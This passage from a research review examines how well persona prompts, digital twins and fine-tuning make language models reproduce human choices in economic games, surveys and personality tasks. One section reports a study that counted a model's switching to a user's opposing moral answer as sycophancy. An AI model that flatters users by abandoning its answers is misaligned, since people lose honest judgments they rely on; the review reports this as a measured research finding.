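On average, the level-k mixture gave people's choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o with no persona did, 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model did and 1.38 times as much as Nash equilibrium did. It predicted choices better than GPT-4o with no persona in 71.5% of games, better than the cognitive hierarchy model in 64% and better than equilibrium in 62%. Because the games were a random sample, these averages should hold for the whole family of games they were drawn from.

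The mixture had a smaller advantage over pure guesswork, which treats every allowed number as equally likely. It gave people's choices only 1.22 times as much probability as guesswork did, and it did significantly better for only seven of the 11 bonus rules. These ratios imply that guesswork beat the default GPT-4o by about 26%, and it also beat the two theories. Much of the mixture's gain over the default may therefore come from spreading the answers out, which any sufficiently varied set of prompts would do. Manning and Horton blended every prediction except the cognitive hierarchy model's with 20% random play, because otherwise a single unexpected choice could make a prediction's score infinitely bad. Other amounts of random play gave similar results. They gave the cognitive hierarchy model a standard setting from earlier research, and it might do better with another.

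### Roles, languages and exemplars

Gao, Lee and colleagues had earlier tried many of the usual ways to make a model answer as people do, in *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (*PNAS*, June 2025). Between February and April 2024, they ran 1,000 sessions with each of eight models, which were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two Claude 3 models and four models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. None of the models matched the students. Most of the more advanced models asked for 19 or 20, while GPT-3.5 spread its requests more widely than people do. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus also gave the same answers in the cycle and costless versions as in the basic game.

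To test demographic personas, the researchers had 143 Americans play the game and put each person's details into a prompt, including age, race, income, education and religion. The models' answers became neither more varied nor more like people's. A person's religion or income may have little to do with how much they request, in which case a good simulation would give a similar spread of answers for every persona. But that spread should still be as wide as people's, and the models' answers were not spread out that way.

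Telling GPT-4 to play as a "rational" player or as a "human" player had no effect, and it asked for 19 either way. Both roles narrowed GPT-3.5's answers to around 15 (the averages were 15.26 and 15.27) and moved them further from the students' distribution, even though the two roles should lead to different play.

The language of the instructions mattered more for GPT-4. It always asked for 19 in English but nearly always asked for 20 in Chinese, although the rules were the same. GPT-3.5's average request ranged from 15.1 in Spanish to 18.1 in German. This prompt sensitivity could mislead a researcher who runs a study in only one language. A model's answers can also change over time. Claude 3 Sonnet asked for 20 in almost every session in April 2024, but its average request fell to 19.03 when the researchers repeated the experiment in October.

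Exemplars had a much stronger effect. Gao and colleagues showed the models three sample answers, each with step-by-step reasoning. The answers were 20, 19 and 18 in one set of samples and 11, 12 and 13 in the other. The researchers concluded that the models mostly copied the samples, but their figures suggest that copying was not the only cause. After seeing 11, 12 and 13, GPT-3.5 asked for 14 in every session, which was not in any of the samples. After seeing 20, 19 and 18, GPT-4 requested 12.5 on average. These models may have continued the number sequence, or GPT-4 may have carried the reasoning in the samples several steps further. In either case, the models did not pick up the rule "think one to three steps ahead" from the exemplars, even though the samples with high numbers spelled out that reasoning. The order of exemplars can matter too.

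Some models did get closer to people this way. Gao and colleagues measured the distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. The high-number samples reduced Llama-3-70B's divergence from 0.42 to 0.16, but the low-number samples left it at 0.42. The improvement therefore depended on choosing samples close to what people do, which a researcher would have to know beforehand.

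### Retrieval and fine-tuning

The researchers also gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 access to Arad and Rubinstein's paper, which contains the students' answers. They used retrieval, which adds relevant passages from a document to the model's input. GPT-4's divergence from the students fell from 0.50 to 0.13, but the mismatch was still statistically significant even though the model had access to their answers.

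Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, did better. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 108 answers with the same distribution as the students', together with reasons they had reconstructed from the paper. Its divergence fell to 0.015, statistically indistinguishable from a perfect match, and GPT-3.5's was 0.03. But this tested the models on their training data, and the "always pick N" prompts pass such a test too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this result does not show how the fine-tuned model would play another game.

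Centaur is a fairer test of what fine-tuning can do. Its developers trained a version of Llama 3.1 on data from many psychology experiments to simulate people in general. Its divergence from the students' answers was 0.20, about half that of the best model without fine-tuning or special prompts. Gao and colleagues count it as another failure because its answers still differed from the students'. Broad training on human choices seems to have helped, but not enough to make Centaur reliable in a new game.

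Asking the models to explain their choices did not settle which rules they followed. Claude 3 Opus sometimes justified a request for 20 as the safest option, sometimes as the fair one, and sometimes with the mistaken belief that 20 would earn the bonus if the other player asked for 19. GPT-4 attributed its 19 to caution about losses, but it did not go lower in the version of the game where doing so costs nothing. A model's explanation may also have little to do with how it chose its answer.

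### Newer models

All the models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may have been trained on text about the game. Gao and colleagues checked for this by asking each model to state the rules. The models almost never could, although they could usually state the rules of a more famous guessing game. Zhang and Sarkar avoided the problem by changing the game. In their version, players choose a number from 50 to 70, with a bonus of 24 for undercutting the other player by exactly two and a bonus of 8 for undercutting by one. The best reply to 70 is therefore 68, not the 69 that a model would choose if it had memorized "subtract one" from the original game.

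Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 27B were tested on the 11–20 money request game and three others. When the prompt described the opponent's depth of reasoning in words, the models usually found the right reply, even for opponents who thought nine steps ahead. When they had to infer the depth from 30 of the opponent's earlier moves, accuracy fell sharply, by amounts that varied between games. The moves contained random noise, but the models struggled even at the lowest noise level, where the moves are enough to identify the opponent's depth reliably. Their mistakes came from using the wrong number of steps, and they rarely miscalculated a best reply.

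This test concerns the opponent's rule, not the agent's own, and it does not compare the models with people. It still supports the view that describing a rule in words conveys it better than sample decisions do. It also shows that lack of ability no longer explains why a model would stop at level 1.

Greater ability may make a model's default play less human. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), larger models reason at higher levels, and beyond some size their play moves away from human behaviour and towards equilibrium. A model's level depends mostly on the type of game, and it stays the same throughout a repeated game. A researcher who wants agents to play like the Tel Aviv students may therefore need to specify the level for new models too.

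### Is a level-k prompt a persona?

Manning and Horton list their level-k prompts under the heading "Persona", and the prompts describe a character, though a thin one. One could therefore object that personas worked very well in this experiment, and that only personas that state no rule fail.

The objection is largely right. Nothing in the results suggests that "You are" is a bad way to begin a prompt. The historical figures and the level-k thinkers differ in whether the description is relevant to choosing a number. But stating an explicit rule is not enough, since "You always pick 17" fails as soon as the game changes. The level-k prompts that worked best were less explicit. They gave a range of levels and let the model choose among them.

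A persona can also help by describing motives, without giving a procedure. In another experiment, Manning and Horton gave GPT-4o scores from 1 to 10 for self-interest, fairness and concern for the combined payoff, and explained what a high score meant. They fitted the scores to six decisions about sharing money and then tested them on 20 two-stage games. The average gap between the shares of agents and people who chose a given option fell from 0.52 to 0.17 for the first player and from 0.29 to 0.15 for the second. On eight new three-player games, it fell only from 0.26 to 0.21. They also tried scores for swimming ability, a passion for taxidermy and fondness for the sitcom *New Girl*, but no combination they tried brought the model closer to people on the original six decisions.

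Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested more systematically what a persona should contain in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*. They took behavioural features from the research literature and had a language model score participants on them from 0 to 10, based on records of their play. They then put the scores into prompts and simulated new participants in games with different rules, including 1,480 designs from Manning and Horton's family. In all three types of game they studied, profiles with a single well-chosen feature predicted the distribution of people's choices better than general-purpose personas or no persona. Adding more features did not clearly help, and some features made the predictions worse than using no profile.

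The profiles worked best on new versions of the game they came from. Na and colleagues also used profiles from one type of game to simulate another, for example by applying profiles from a game about contributing to a common fund to a bargaining game. The gains were uneven, and some predictions became less accurate than with no profile. These results concern whole populations, and predicting what a particular person will do is a separate problem.

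## Predicting real people's answers from their survey records

To predict a particular person's answers, a researcher can put far more about that person into the prompt, such as a long interview transcript or hundreds of earlier answers. If personas fail mainly because they are too short, this detail should help.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) started this line of work with *Out of One, Many*. They turned demographic facts about survey respondents into short first-person backstories and had GPT-3 answer as each respondent. They called the result a "silicon sample" and found that it reproduced many of the differences between American social and political groups.

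*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) studied individuals rather than groups. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes. A language model read each person's transcript and answered the survey as that person. In the first version of the study, from 2024, the model reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own two weeks later.

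Researchers call a model with such a record of a real person a digital twin. Park and colleagues did not release their data, so Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a public dataset, *Twin-2K-500*, for the same purpose. In it, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions on topics including their background, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. They later answered 88 of the questions a second time. GPT-4.1-mini received each person's record without those 88 questions and predicted the missing answers. Its accuracy was 71.7%, which is 88% of people's own accuracy (81.7%) in repeating their earlier answers.

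For most questions, accuracy is 100% minus the distance between the prediction and the answer, as a percentage of the scale. Random guesses score 59.2% on this measure, which is 72% of what people achieve, so the 88% is much less impressive than it sounds.

### Four parts of an answer

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, worked out how much of such a score reflects knowledge of the individual. They split the answer *y* of person *j* to question *k* into four parts:

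$$y_{jk} = m_k + t_j + q_{jk} + e_{jk}$$

Here *m* is the average answer to the question, and *t* is the person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others. The question-specific part, *q*, is the person's lasting response to that question beyond the general tendency, and *e* is noise that changes when the person answers again.

The table below uses invented numbers for two people who rate three statements from 0 to 100.

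| Person | Statement | Average | Tendency | Question-specific | Noise | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | I read reviews before buying | 80 | +5 | −5 | +2 | 82 |
| Ana | I enjoy unfamiliar food | 50 | +5 | +20 | −4 | 71 |
| Ana | I would pay more for local goods | 30 | +5 | −15 | +3 | 23 |
| Ben | I read reviews before buying | 80 | −5 | +5 | −4 | 76 |
| Ben | I enjoy unfamiliar food | 50 | −5 | −25 | +5 | 25 |
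| Ben | I would pay more for local goods | 30 | −5 | +20 | −2 | 43 |

Suppose a program has no information about Ana or Ben and predicts the average answer to each statement. Its errors are 2, 21 and 7 points for Ana and 4, 25 and 13 for Ben. The average error is 12 points, so its accuracy is 88%. Its predictions also correlate 0.90 with Ana's three answers and 0.72 with Ben's, because both, like most people, agree most with the statement about reviews. But it predicts the same answers for both, so its predictions can't be used to tell which of them enjoys unfamiliar food.

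To find out whether a model can tell people apart, a researcher has to remove the average answer first. Ahn and colleagues subtracted it from both the real and the predicted answers for each person and question. They then squared the correlation between the real and predicted deviations to get the share of the variation in personal deviations that the predictions explain. A program that always predicts the average explains none of this variation.

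Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that favour using language models as stand-ins for people. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of the six reported how accurate the average answer would have been as a prediction.

Ahn and colleagues made the comparison on four public datasets, using predictions from the original studies' models. One is the Megastudy, described in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. Another dataset contains Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3 predictions for an American election survey. A third, SocSci210, collects 210 social science experiments.

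| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy (%) | Accuracy of the average answer (%) | Personal deviations explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.44 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.28 |
| Election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77 |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.83 |

The average answer beat the model in all four. The comparison slightly favors the averages, because they came from other participants' answers to the same questions, and no such answers exist for a new question. The models had to predict the averages, and GPT-4.1 did this fairly well in the Megastudy, where its average prediction for each question correlated 0.77 with the human average. Digital twins may therefore still be useful for estimating what a population thinks, but an accuracy of 76% is not evidence that a twin captures anything about the person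 it represents.

### What a longer record adds

The Megastudy allows a direct test of richer personas because Peng and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 with three amounts of information about each person. Its predictions explained 0.10% of the variation in personal deviations with an empty persona, 2.19% with 14 demographic facts, and 4.44% (a correlation of 0.21) with the full record of about 128,000 characters.

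This gain is small, but it shows that the full record contains information about the person that GPT-4.1 can use. The full record explained twice as much as demographics alone. When Ahn and colleagues matched each participant with the predictions for someone else in the same study, the explained share never rose above 0.036% in 10,000 reshuffles.

On Peng and colleagues' own measures, accuracy was 74.8% with the full record and 74.6% with demographics alone, a difference that could easily be chance. But the average correlation between twins and people, calculated separately for each outcome, rose from 0.15 to 0.20. They explain the contrast with an example of two people who rate their feeling of lacking control as 2 and 4 out of 7. The model might predict 3 for both from demographics alone, but 3 and 5 from the full record. Each prediction is still one point off, but the two people are now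 in the right order.

Neither newer models nor more elaborate prompts improved on the 4.44%. Predictions from GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro explained between 2.19% and 3.44%. The amount of text also mattered little, since Peng and colleagues got very similar results from a summary one tenth as long as the full record.

People's inconsistency is not the main reason for the low figures. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, a median of about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues estimated from these repeated answers that 61.2% of the variation in personal deviations was stable and 38.8% was noise. GPT-4.1-mini's 5.28% is about a tenth of the stable share.

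Of the 61.2 points of stable variation, general tendencies accounted for only 6.4 and question-specific responses for 54.8. The model recovered about a third of the general part and a tenth of the question-specific part. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the question-specific part, and missed the rest because those answers contain noise too. No persona should be expected to match an earlier answer to the same question, but the 58% shows that people differ in many lasting ways that a model could miss.

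### Where the record bears on the question

How much GPT-4.1-mini recovered depended heavily on the topic. On ten Twin-2K-500 questions about whether people supported particular policies, the question-specific part it recovered amounted to 13.4% of the variation in personal deviations. On 29 questions outside the policy task, it amounted to 0.4%. Lasting individual differences accounted for similar shares of the variation in both sets, 55.7% for the policy questions and 49.7% for the others.

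This is probably because a general description helps predict a particular choice only when it bears on that choice. Each record includes the person's party and political ideology, which are strongly related to views on policy. Scores for extraversion and numeracy are much less useful for predicting how someone will judge a doctor whose patient died in surgery. The success of Na and colleagues' single-feature profiles in economic games fits this pattern.

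GPT-4.1-mini seems to fall back on its default behaviour when a person's survey record contains little relevant information. One question in Twin-2K-500 offered a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their simulated twins did. In a choice between two lotteries, the people were split, but the model chose the safer one for every twin, even though it had more than two hours of each person's answers.

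Digital twins can reproduce an average effect without predicting individual people's answers. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reanalysed 12 of the Twin-2K-500 experiments. One tests the framing effect, in which people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses. The twins showed an effect of 0.94 standard deviations, against 0.76 for people, but within each version of the question, the correlation between twins and their human counterparts was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, in an experiment where the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction. Even that correlation would reduce the variance of an estimated effect by at most 7%, so the twins would save a researcher very few human participants.

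Even on policy questions, a model can rank people sensibly and still get their views wrong. About 45% of the participants supported increased deportations, but 74% of their twins opposed them.

Ahn and colleagues caution that the contrast between policy and other questions could arise either because the records lack the relevant information or because the model fails to use information they contain.

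Their reference calculation suggests that the language models leave some information unused. They fitted a ridge regression, which predicts an answer as a weighted sum of many facts and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise. For each question, they estimated the weights from some participants and predicted the answers of others. The regression explained 9.00% of the variation in personal deviations in the Megastudy and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.44% and 5.28% for the language models.

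The regression had a large advantage because it learned from other people's answers to the target question. Those answers show which facts in the record matter and by how much, whereas the language model had to estimate this from general knowledge. The records seem to contain at least two to three times as much usable information as the models extracted, though extracting it may require data the models did not have. Even the regression left three quarters of the stable variation in Twin-2K-500 unexplained. Some of that variation may depend on more complicated patterns in the records, but much of it probably can't be predicted from them.

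Even data on a relevant topic may not be enough to predict a person's answers. In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed knowledge workers in depth about how they work, then had agents based on the interviews rate ideas for new AI products. The agents came close to the overall distribution of people's ratings but failed to reproduce the ratings of the individuals they were based on.

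### Fine-tuning on people's answers

Fine-tuning, which might teach a model how to use a person's record, made individual predictions worse in both of the twins that Ahn and colleagues could compare with their original models. After Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the question-specific part it recovered in the Megastudy fell from 4.31% to 1.71% of the variation in personal deviations. For Toubia and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, the figure fell from 5.67% to 0.52%.

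Fine-tuning nevertheless brought the spread of GPT-4.1's predictions closer to the human spread, from 63% of it to 93% for a typical question. But most of the added variation didn't match the real differences between people, and the model's average answers became less accurate. A researcher who checked only the spread would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

These attempts at fine-tuning were modest. Toubia and colleagues trained their model lightly on 500 people, and Peng and colleagues reported that theirs became worse at following instructions. SocSci210 offers a larger test, since its developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 170 of the 210 studies. One version explained 7.57% of the variation in personal deviations in those 170 studies but only 0.73% in the other 40. A version trained with a different method reached 1.83% in the other 40, about the same as GPT-4o-mini without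 fine-tuning (1.77%). The training helped with familiar studies but did not teach the model to predict individuals in general.

### Answers that fit the profile too well

Models can rely too much on a persona as well as pay it too little attention. Suchecki and Florès (2026) found this over-reliance in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They built 14,000 personas, each from the attributes of one European Social Survey respondent, including country and personal values. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions using these personas, and compared the answers with those of the real respondents.

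The attributes in the persona explained 19% of the variation in real people's answers. An ideal predictor with only these attributes would give the average answer for each type of person, so its predictions would also have 19% of the human variation. The persona produced variation in the models' answers equal to 62% of the human variation for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini. The models therefore exaggerated the differences between types of people by a factor of two to three.

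The models completed stereotypes on a large scale. Their answers correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for the profile, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answer. The best correlation with a person's actual answer that anyone could expect from these attributes is about 0.44, which is how strongly people's own answers correlate with the typical answer for their profile.

The models also relied on fewer attributes than a good predictor would. Personal values produced more than half of the persona's effect on Gemini's answers and about 70% for GPT-5-mini, compared with a third for people. The attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to have the most influence. When Suchecki and Florès removed the most influential attribute from the prompt, the second most influential one took its place in 13 of the 15 questions. Running the same persona repeatedly did not reproduce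 individual differences, because the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation in people's answers that the persona leaves unexplained.

Peng and colleagues see the same tendency in the Megastudy, even with 500 answers in the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers from twins given the full record differed on average by 0.13 from those of twins given only demographics, by 0.18 from those of twins given an empty persona, and by 0.25 from the real person's. The researchers conclude that the twins rely heavily on demographics and the model's defaults. The comparison somewhat overstates the problem because real answers contain noise, so even a perfect prediction of someone's lasting views would differ noticeably from their answers on a given day.

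### What the datasets' creators found next

The creators of Twin-2K-500 broadly accept the limits of their twins. Four of the six also worked on the Megastudy. DAPLab, their research group at Columbia University, says in its summary of the two projects that twins can capture relative differences between people but struggle to predict individuals precisely.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Park and colleagues, who published a new version of their interview study in November 2026, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. Two of them had also worked on SocSci210. The new version includes the kind of baseline that the earlier one lacked, though it is not a direct reply to Ahn and colleagues.

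| Prediction of GSS answers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3 |
| Agent with demographics | 60.4 |
| Agent with survey answers | 69.3 |
| Agent with interview | 69.4 |
| Agent with interview and survey answers | 72.8 |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5 |

Demographics predicted people's answers barely more accurately than always guessing the most common answer. Using the interview and survey answers together closed about two thirds of the gap between that guess's accuracy and people's consistency with their own answers. The Megastudy found a much smaller benefit from a rich persona.

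Park and colleagues also checked whether their agents had the problem that Peng and colleagues described. Agents given demographics agreed 75% of the time with an agent that had no information about the person, but only 61% of the time with the person. Agents given the interview and survey answers agreed 64% of the time with the uninformed agent and 73% of the time with the person, so their answers were further from the default and closer to the individual's.

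Several differences could explain the better results. Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than any model in the Megastudy, and the interviews provide a different kind of information, but the most important difference is probably the questions. The GSS covers work, religion, family and social attitudes, which come up naturally in a long conversation about someone's life. Peng and colleagues had objected that nobody could judge the 2024 result without knowing how much the interviews overlapped with the survey. According to Park and colleagues, who removed duplicated questions, the interviews contain the answer to about one in ten of the scored questions and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

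The amount of biographical detail again made little difference. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A bullet-point summary of the interview reached 68.7%. Most of the accuracy seems to come from a few relevant facts, and a shorter transcript usually still contains enough of them.

Fine-tuning was more successful here too. A Qwen3.5-27B model reached 75.2% after training on other participants' records and their answers to the target questions. Ahn and colleagues' ridge regression had the same advantage, which supports the view that a model must learn how other people's records relate to a question before it can make full use of a new person's record. A company that wants to predict answers to a new question would first have to ask some of its customers that question.

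None of this extra information helped predict what people did in five economic games with real money at stake. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for agents given demographics and 0.29 for agents given the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while people who played again differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The agents also chose too much like a player who only maximizes earnings, and the richer personas did not correct this. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and what they value, but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake.

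## Agents that report an assigned trait but do not act on it

A personality questionnaire tests how a model describes its assigned character, and a good description is compatible with many decision rules. Questionnaires are still a tempting way to check whether a persona works because they are easy to run and well established. The gap that Park and colleagues suspected between self-description and choice can be even wider with assigned personas.

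Most of these questionnaires measure the Big Five traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and unstable moods). Respondents rate general statements about themselves, usually from 1 to 5.

### A card game and a moral dilemma

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models personas built from words associated with a single trait. One persona was agreeable, and the other was high in self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and stick to goals. The models ranged from small open ones such as Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B. Each model filled in questionnaires and did a task in which the trait should matter.

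The self-regulation task was a text version of the Columbia Card Task, which psychologists use to measure risk-taking. The model must choose in advance how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Each good card earns points, while a bad card loses points and ends the game.

Suppose one of 32 cards is bad and subtracts 250 points, and each good card adds 20 (these payoffs are invented). A player who plans to turn *n* cards will hit the bad one with probability *n*/32, and the average score is *n*(380 − 10*n*)/32.

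| Cards to turn | Chance of hitting the bad card | Points if it stays hidden | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 200 | 87.5 |
| 19 | 59% | 380 | 112.8 |
| 28 | 88% | 560 | 87.5 |

Ten cards and 28 cards have the same average, so the choice between them depends only on risk. People with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. A model that acted on the persona would therefore give a lower number than it does by default.

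With the agreeable persona, the model answered moral dilemmas with yes or no. It then saw each dilemma again, with a user arguing for the opposite answer. Han and colleagues counted a switch to the user's side as sycophancy. Agreeable people tend to conform more, so the agreeable persona should have switched more often.

The effect was measured with a logistic regression that predicted from a model's scores whether the persona was present. A large coefficient means that the scores strongly indicate the persona's presence. The ranges below cover three ways of writing each persona.

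| Persona | Coefficient for the self-reported trait | Coefficient for behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (switching sides) |
| Self-regulated | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (cards turned) |

A coefficient of 3.6 means that a one-standard-deviation rise in self-reported agreeableness multiplies the odds that the persona was present by about 37, and a coefficient of 4.4 means a factor of about 81. For switching sides, the factors range from 0.95 to 1.38. Some of the switching results were statistically significant, so the agreeable persona had some effect, but none of the card game results were significant.

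The questionnaire was easier for the model than the tasks were. The persona consisted of trait words and the questionnaire covered the same traits, so a model could score well just by matching words with similar meanings. Word matching doesn't help in the card game, where the model has to work out which number a self-controlled person would name.

Its prompt also includes the instruction "Your goal is to maximize total points", which favors the same answer for every persona. With the payoffs above, that answer is 19, and a self-controlled person might well choose it too. Similarly, a kind person with firm principles could refuse to switch sides in a moral dilemma. The experiment is good evidence that questionnaire scores do little to predict these choices, but weaker evidence that the models acted out of character, because the persona descriptions don't specify which choices would be in character.

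The self-regulated persona also had side effects on self-reports of other traits. In the six smaller models, tested without a persona, higher self-regulation went with higher agreeableness and openness. The persona lowered both, and it raised conscientiousness even more clearly than self-regulation itself.

### Decisions checked on people first

Such a test is fairer if the decision has been shown to reflect the trait in people. In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) wrote short scenarios, each aimed at one narrow aspect of a Big Five trait, and gave them to Chinese participants along with a standard questionnaire. They kept a scenario only if people's decisions correlated with their self-reports, and rewrote and retested the others. Eleven scenarios remained after three rounds, with correlations from 0.21 for trust to 0.54 for productiveness, based on 47 or 94 people each.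 Selecting scenarios this way tends to inflate the correlations, so they would probably be somewhat weaker in a new group of participants.

In one scenario, the participant is buying a cup for an office desk. The standard model costs 99 points and works perfectly but looks plain. An "Artistic Upgrade Pack" would add a painting, a line of poetry or music without making the cup more useful. The participant says how many extra points, from 0 to 99, they would pay for it, then explains why in two or three sentences. Someone with a strong sense of beauty should offer more than someone without one.

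GPT-5.4 gave each decision and its explanation a single score from 1 to 5, and a statistical adjustment then matched the scores to the spread of people's self-reports. Because the explanation counts too, a model can get credit for sounding like the character, which may make its behaviour look closer to the persona than its decisions alone would.

The researchers then assigned each trait at a high level (4) or a low level (2) and measured how far the self-reports and decisions of 14 models were from the assigned level. A model that ignored the persona and always scored between 2 and 4 would be off by exactly 1 on average, because the distances from any such score to 2 and to 4 add up to 2.

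| Model | Self-report's distance from the assigned level | Decisions' distance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| GLM-5 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Average of all 14 models | 0.44 | 0.59 |

Decisions were further from the target than self-reports in 12 of the 14 models, though in a few the difference was tiny. But the average of 0.59 is well below 1, so the personas did affect decisions, and more clearly than in the card game. Several of the newer models described the assigned character almost perfectly but only partly acted on it. The distances don't show whether a model fell short of the target or overshot it, so some of the error may come from exaggeration.

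In the breakdown by trait, which covers the models without a persona, 13 of the 14 reported less neuroticism than their decisions showed. GLM-5, for example, rated itself 1.08 but scored 3.39 on its decisions. All 14 reported more conscientiousness than their decisions showed, while nine reported less openness. A tendency to give socially desirable answers could explain the first two patterns but not the third. People's average self-reports and decisions differed by less than 0.2 on every trait, partly because the adjustment matches decision scores to people's self-reports.

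The gap narrowed when the model had to name its traits, decide which of them the situation involved, and plan a consistent action before choosing. This procedure reduced the average gap by 21% and helped 12 of 13 models. In a comparison on seven models, reminding the model of its persona narrowed the gap about four fifths as much as the full procedure did, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning widened it slightly on average. Part of the problem, then, is that models do not apply the persona to the decision unless the prompt makes them.

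### From a persona to a plan of conquest

*Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (Licato, Steinle and Hollis, 2025) tests two ways of turning a persona into a style of play. It uses PERIL, a computer game similar to the board game Risk, in which players win by occupying every region on a map.

In both, a program chooses the moves instead of the language model. Before the game, the procedure sets weights from 0 to 100 on 40 heuristics, such as "attack if you have at least twice as many units as the defender". These weights amount to an explicit decision rule. Each turn, the program lists the legal moves, scores each one using the weights, and draws a move at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely.

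In the direct procedure, the model receives the persona, the rules of the game and the list of heuristics, and assigns a weight to each heuristic. In the inventory procedure, the model answers a questionnaire in character without being given the heuristics, rating first-person statements from −2 (very false) to +2 (very true). For example, agreeing with a statement about preferring to spread one's influence to quieter, outlying regions adds points to heuristics such as placing units away from enemies, and subtracts points from their opposites. A formula then turns the totals into weights. A heuristic with no net points keeps the default weight of 5, and one with the maximum gets 52.5.

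Licato and colleagues chose 50 very different personas from a collection of 175,000, based on GPT-4o-mini's ratings of qualities such as strategic thinking. The personas then played tournaments of 1,225 two-player games. If the personas carried over into play, the strategic thinkers should have earned higher skill ratings. The table shows the correlations between strategic-thinking ratings and skill ratings, across two tournaments for GPT-4o and four for each of the other models.

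| Model that set the weights or answered the questionnaire | Direct | Inventory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.05 and 0.08 | 0.40 and 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.09 to 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.57 |
| Mistral Small | 0.00 to 0.26 | 0.24 to 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.06 to 0.11 | 0.21 to 0.39 |

In the first GPT-4o tournament with the inventory, a geopolitical strategist came first and a young child laughing at a street performer came last. (A person with a fear of throwing things away came fifth.)

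The questionnaire behind this result differs from an ordinary personality test because it has a fixed key that specifies which heuristics each answer raises or lowers. GPT-4 drafted the statements and the researchers edited them. The persona determines the answers, and the key links those answers to actions, which persona prompts usually fail to do. The result therefore does little to support using ordinary personality tests to predict how an agent will act.

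Skill ratings also measure character only indirectly. A reckless general and a cautious one might win equally often, so the correlations can't show whether either played in character. The direct procedure did produce more consistent rankings. When the same players met in a second tournament, its rankings correlated with those from the first at 0.52 for direct players but only 0.28 for inventory players. The direct weights therefore made some players reliably stronger than others, but the differences had little to do with how strategic their personas were.

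### Different moves, but not always the intended ones

The direct PERIL players show that a persona can change an agent's behaviour without installing the rule its author intended. In the formula from the first section, any shift in the weights changes the agent's choices, but the persona works as intended only if the weight moves towards that rule.

In chess, the trait an agent reports and the moves it chooses can be measured separately. *Do Prompted Strategic Personas Influence Decision Making in Large Language Models?* (2026) asked for a move in each of 199 chess positions under four prompts: neutral, aggressive, defensive, and a beginner who cares about winning material. Isolated positions avoid the problem that one early difference in a full game changes everything that follows.

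With the aggressive persona, the agent chose the same move as with the neutral prompt only 26.0% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the defensive persona and 29.5% for the materialist. The personas may not account for all of this apparently large effect, because a model may choose differently when it sees the same neutral prompt twice. The study's abstract does not include how often the model repeats its choice or name the model, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement the personas caused.

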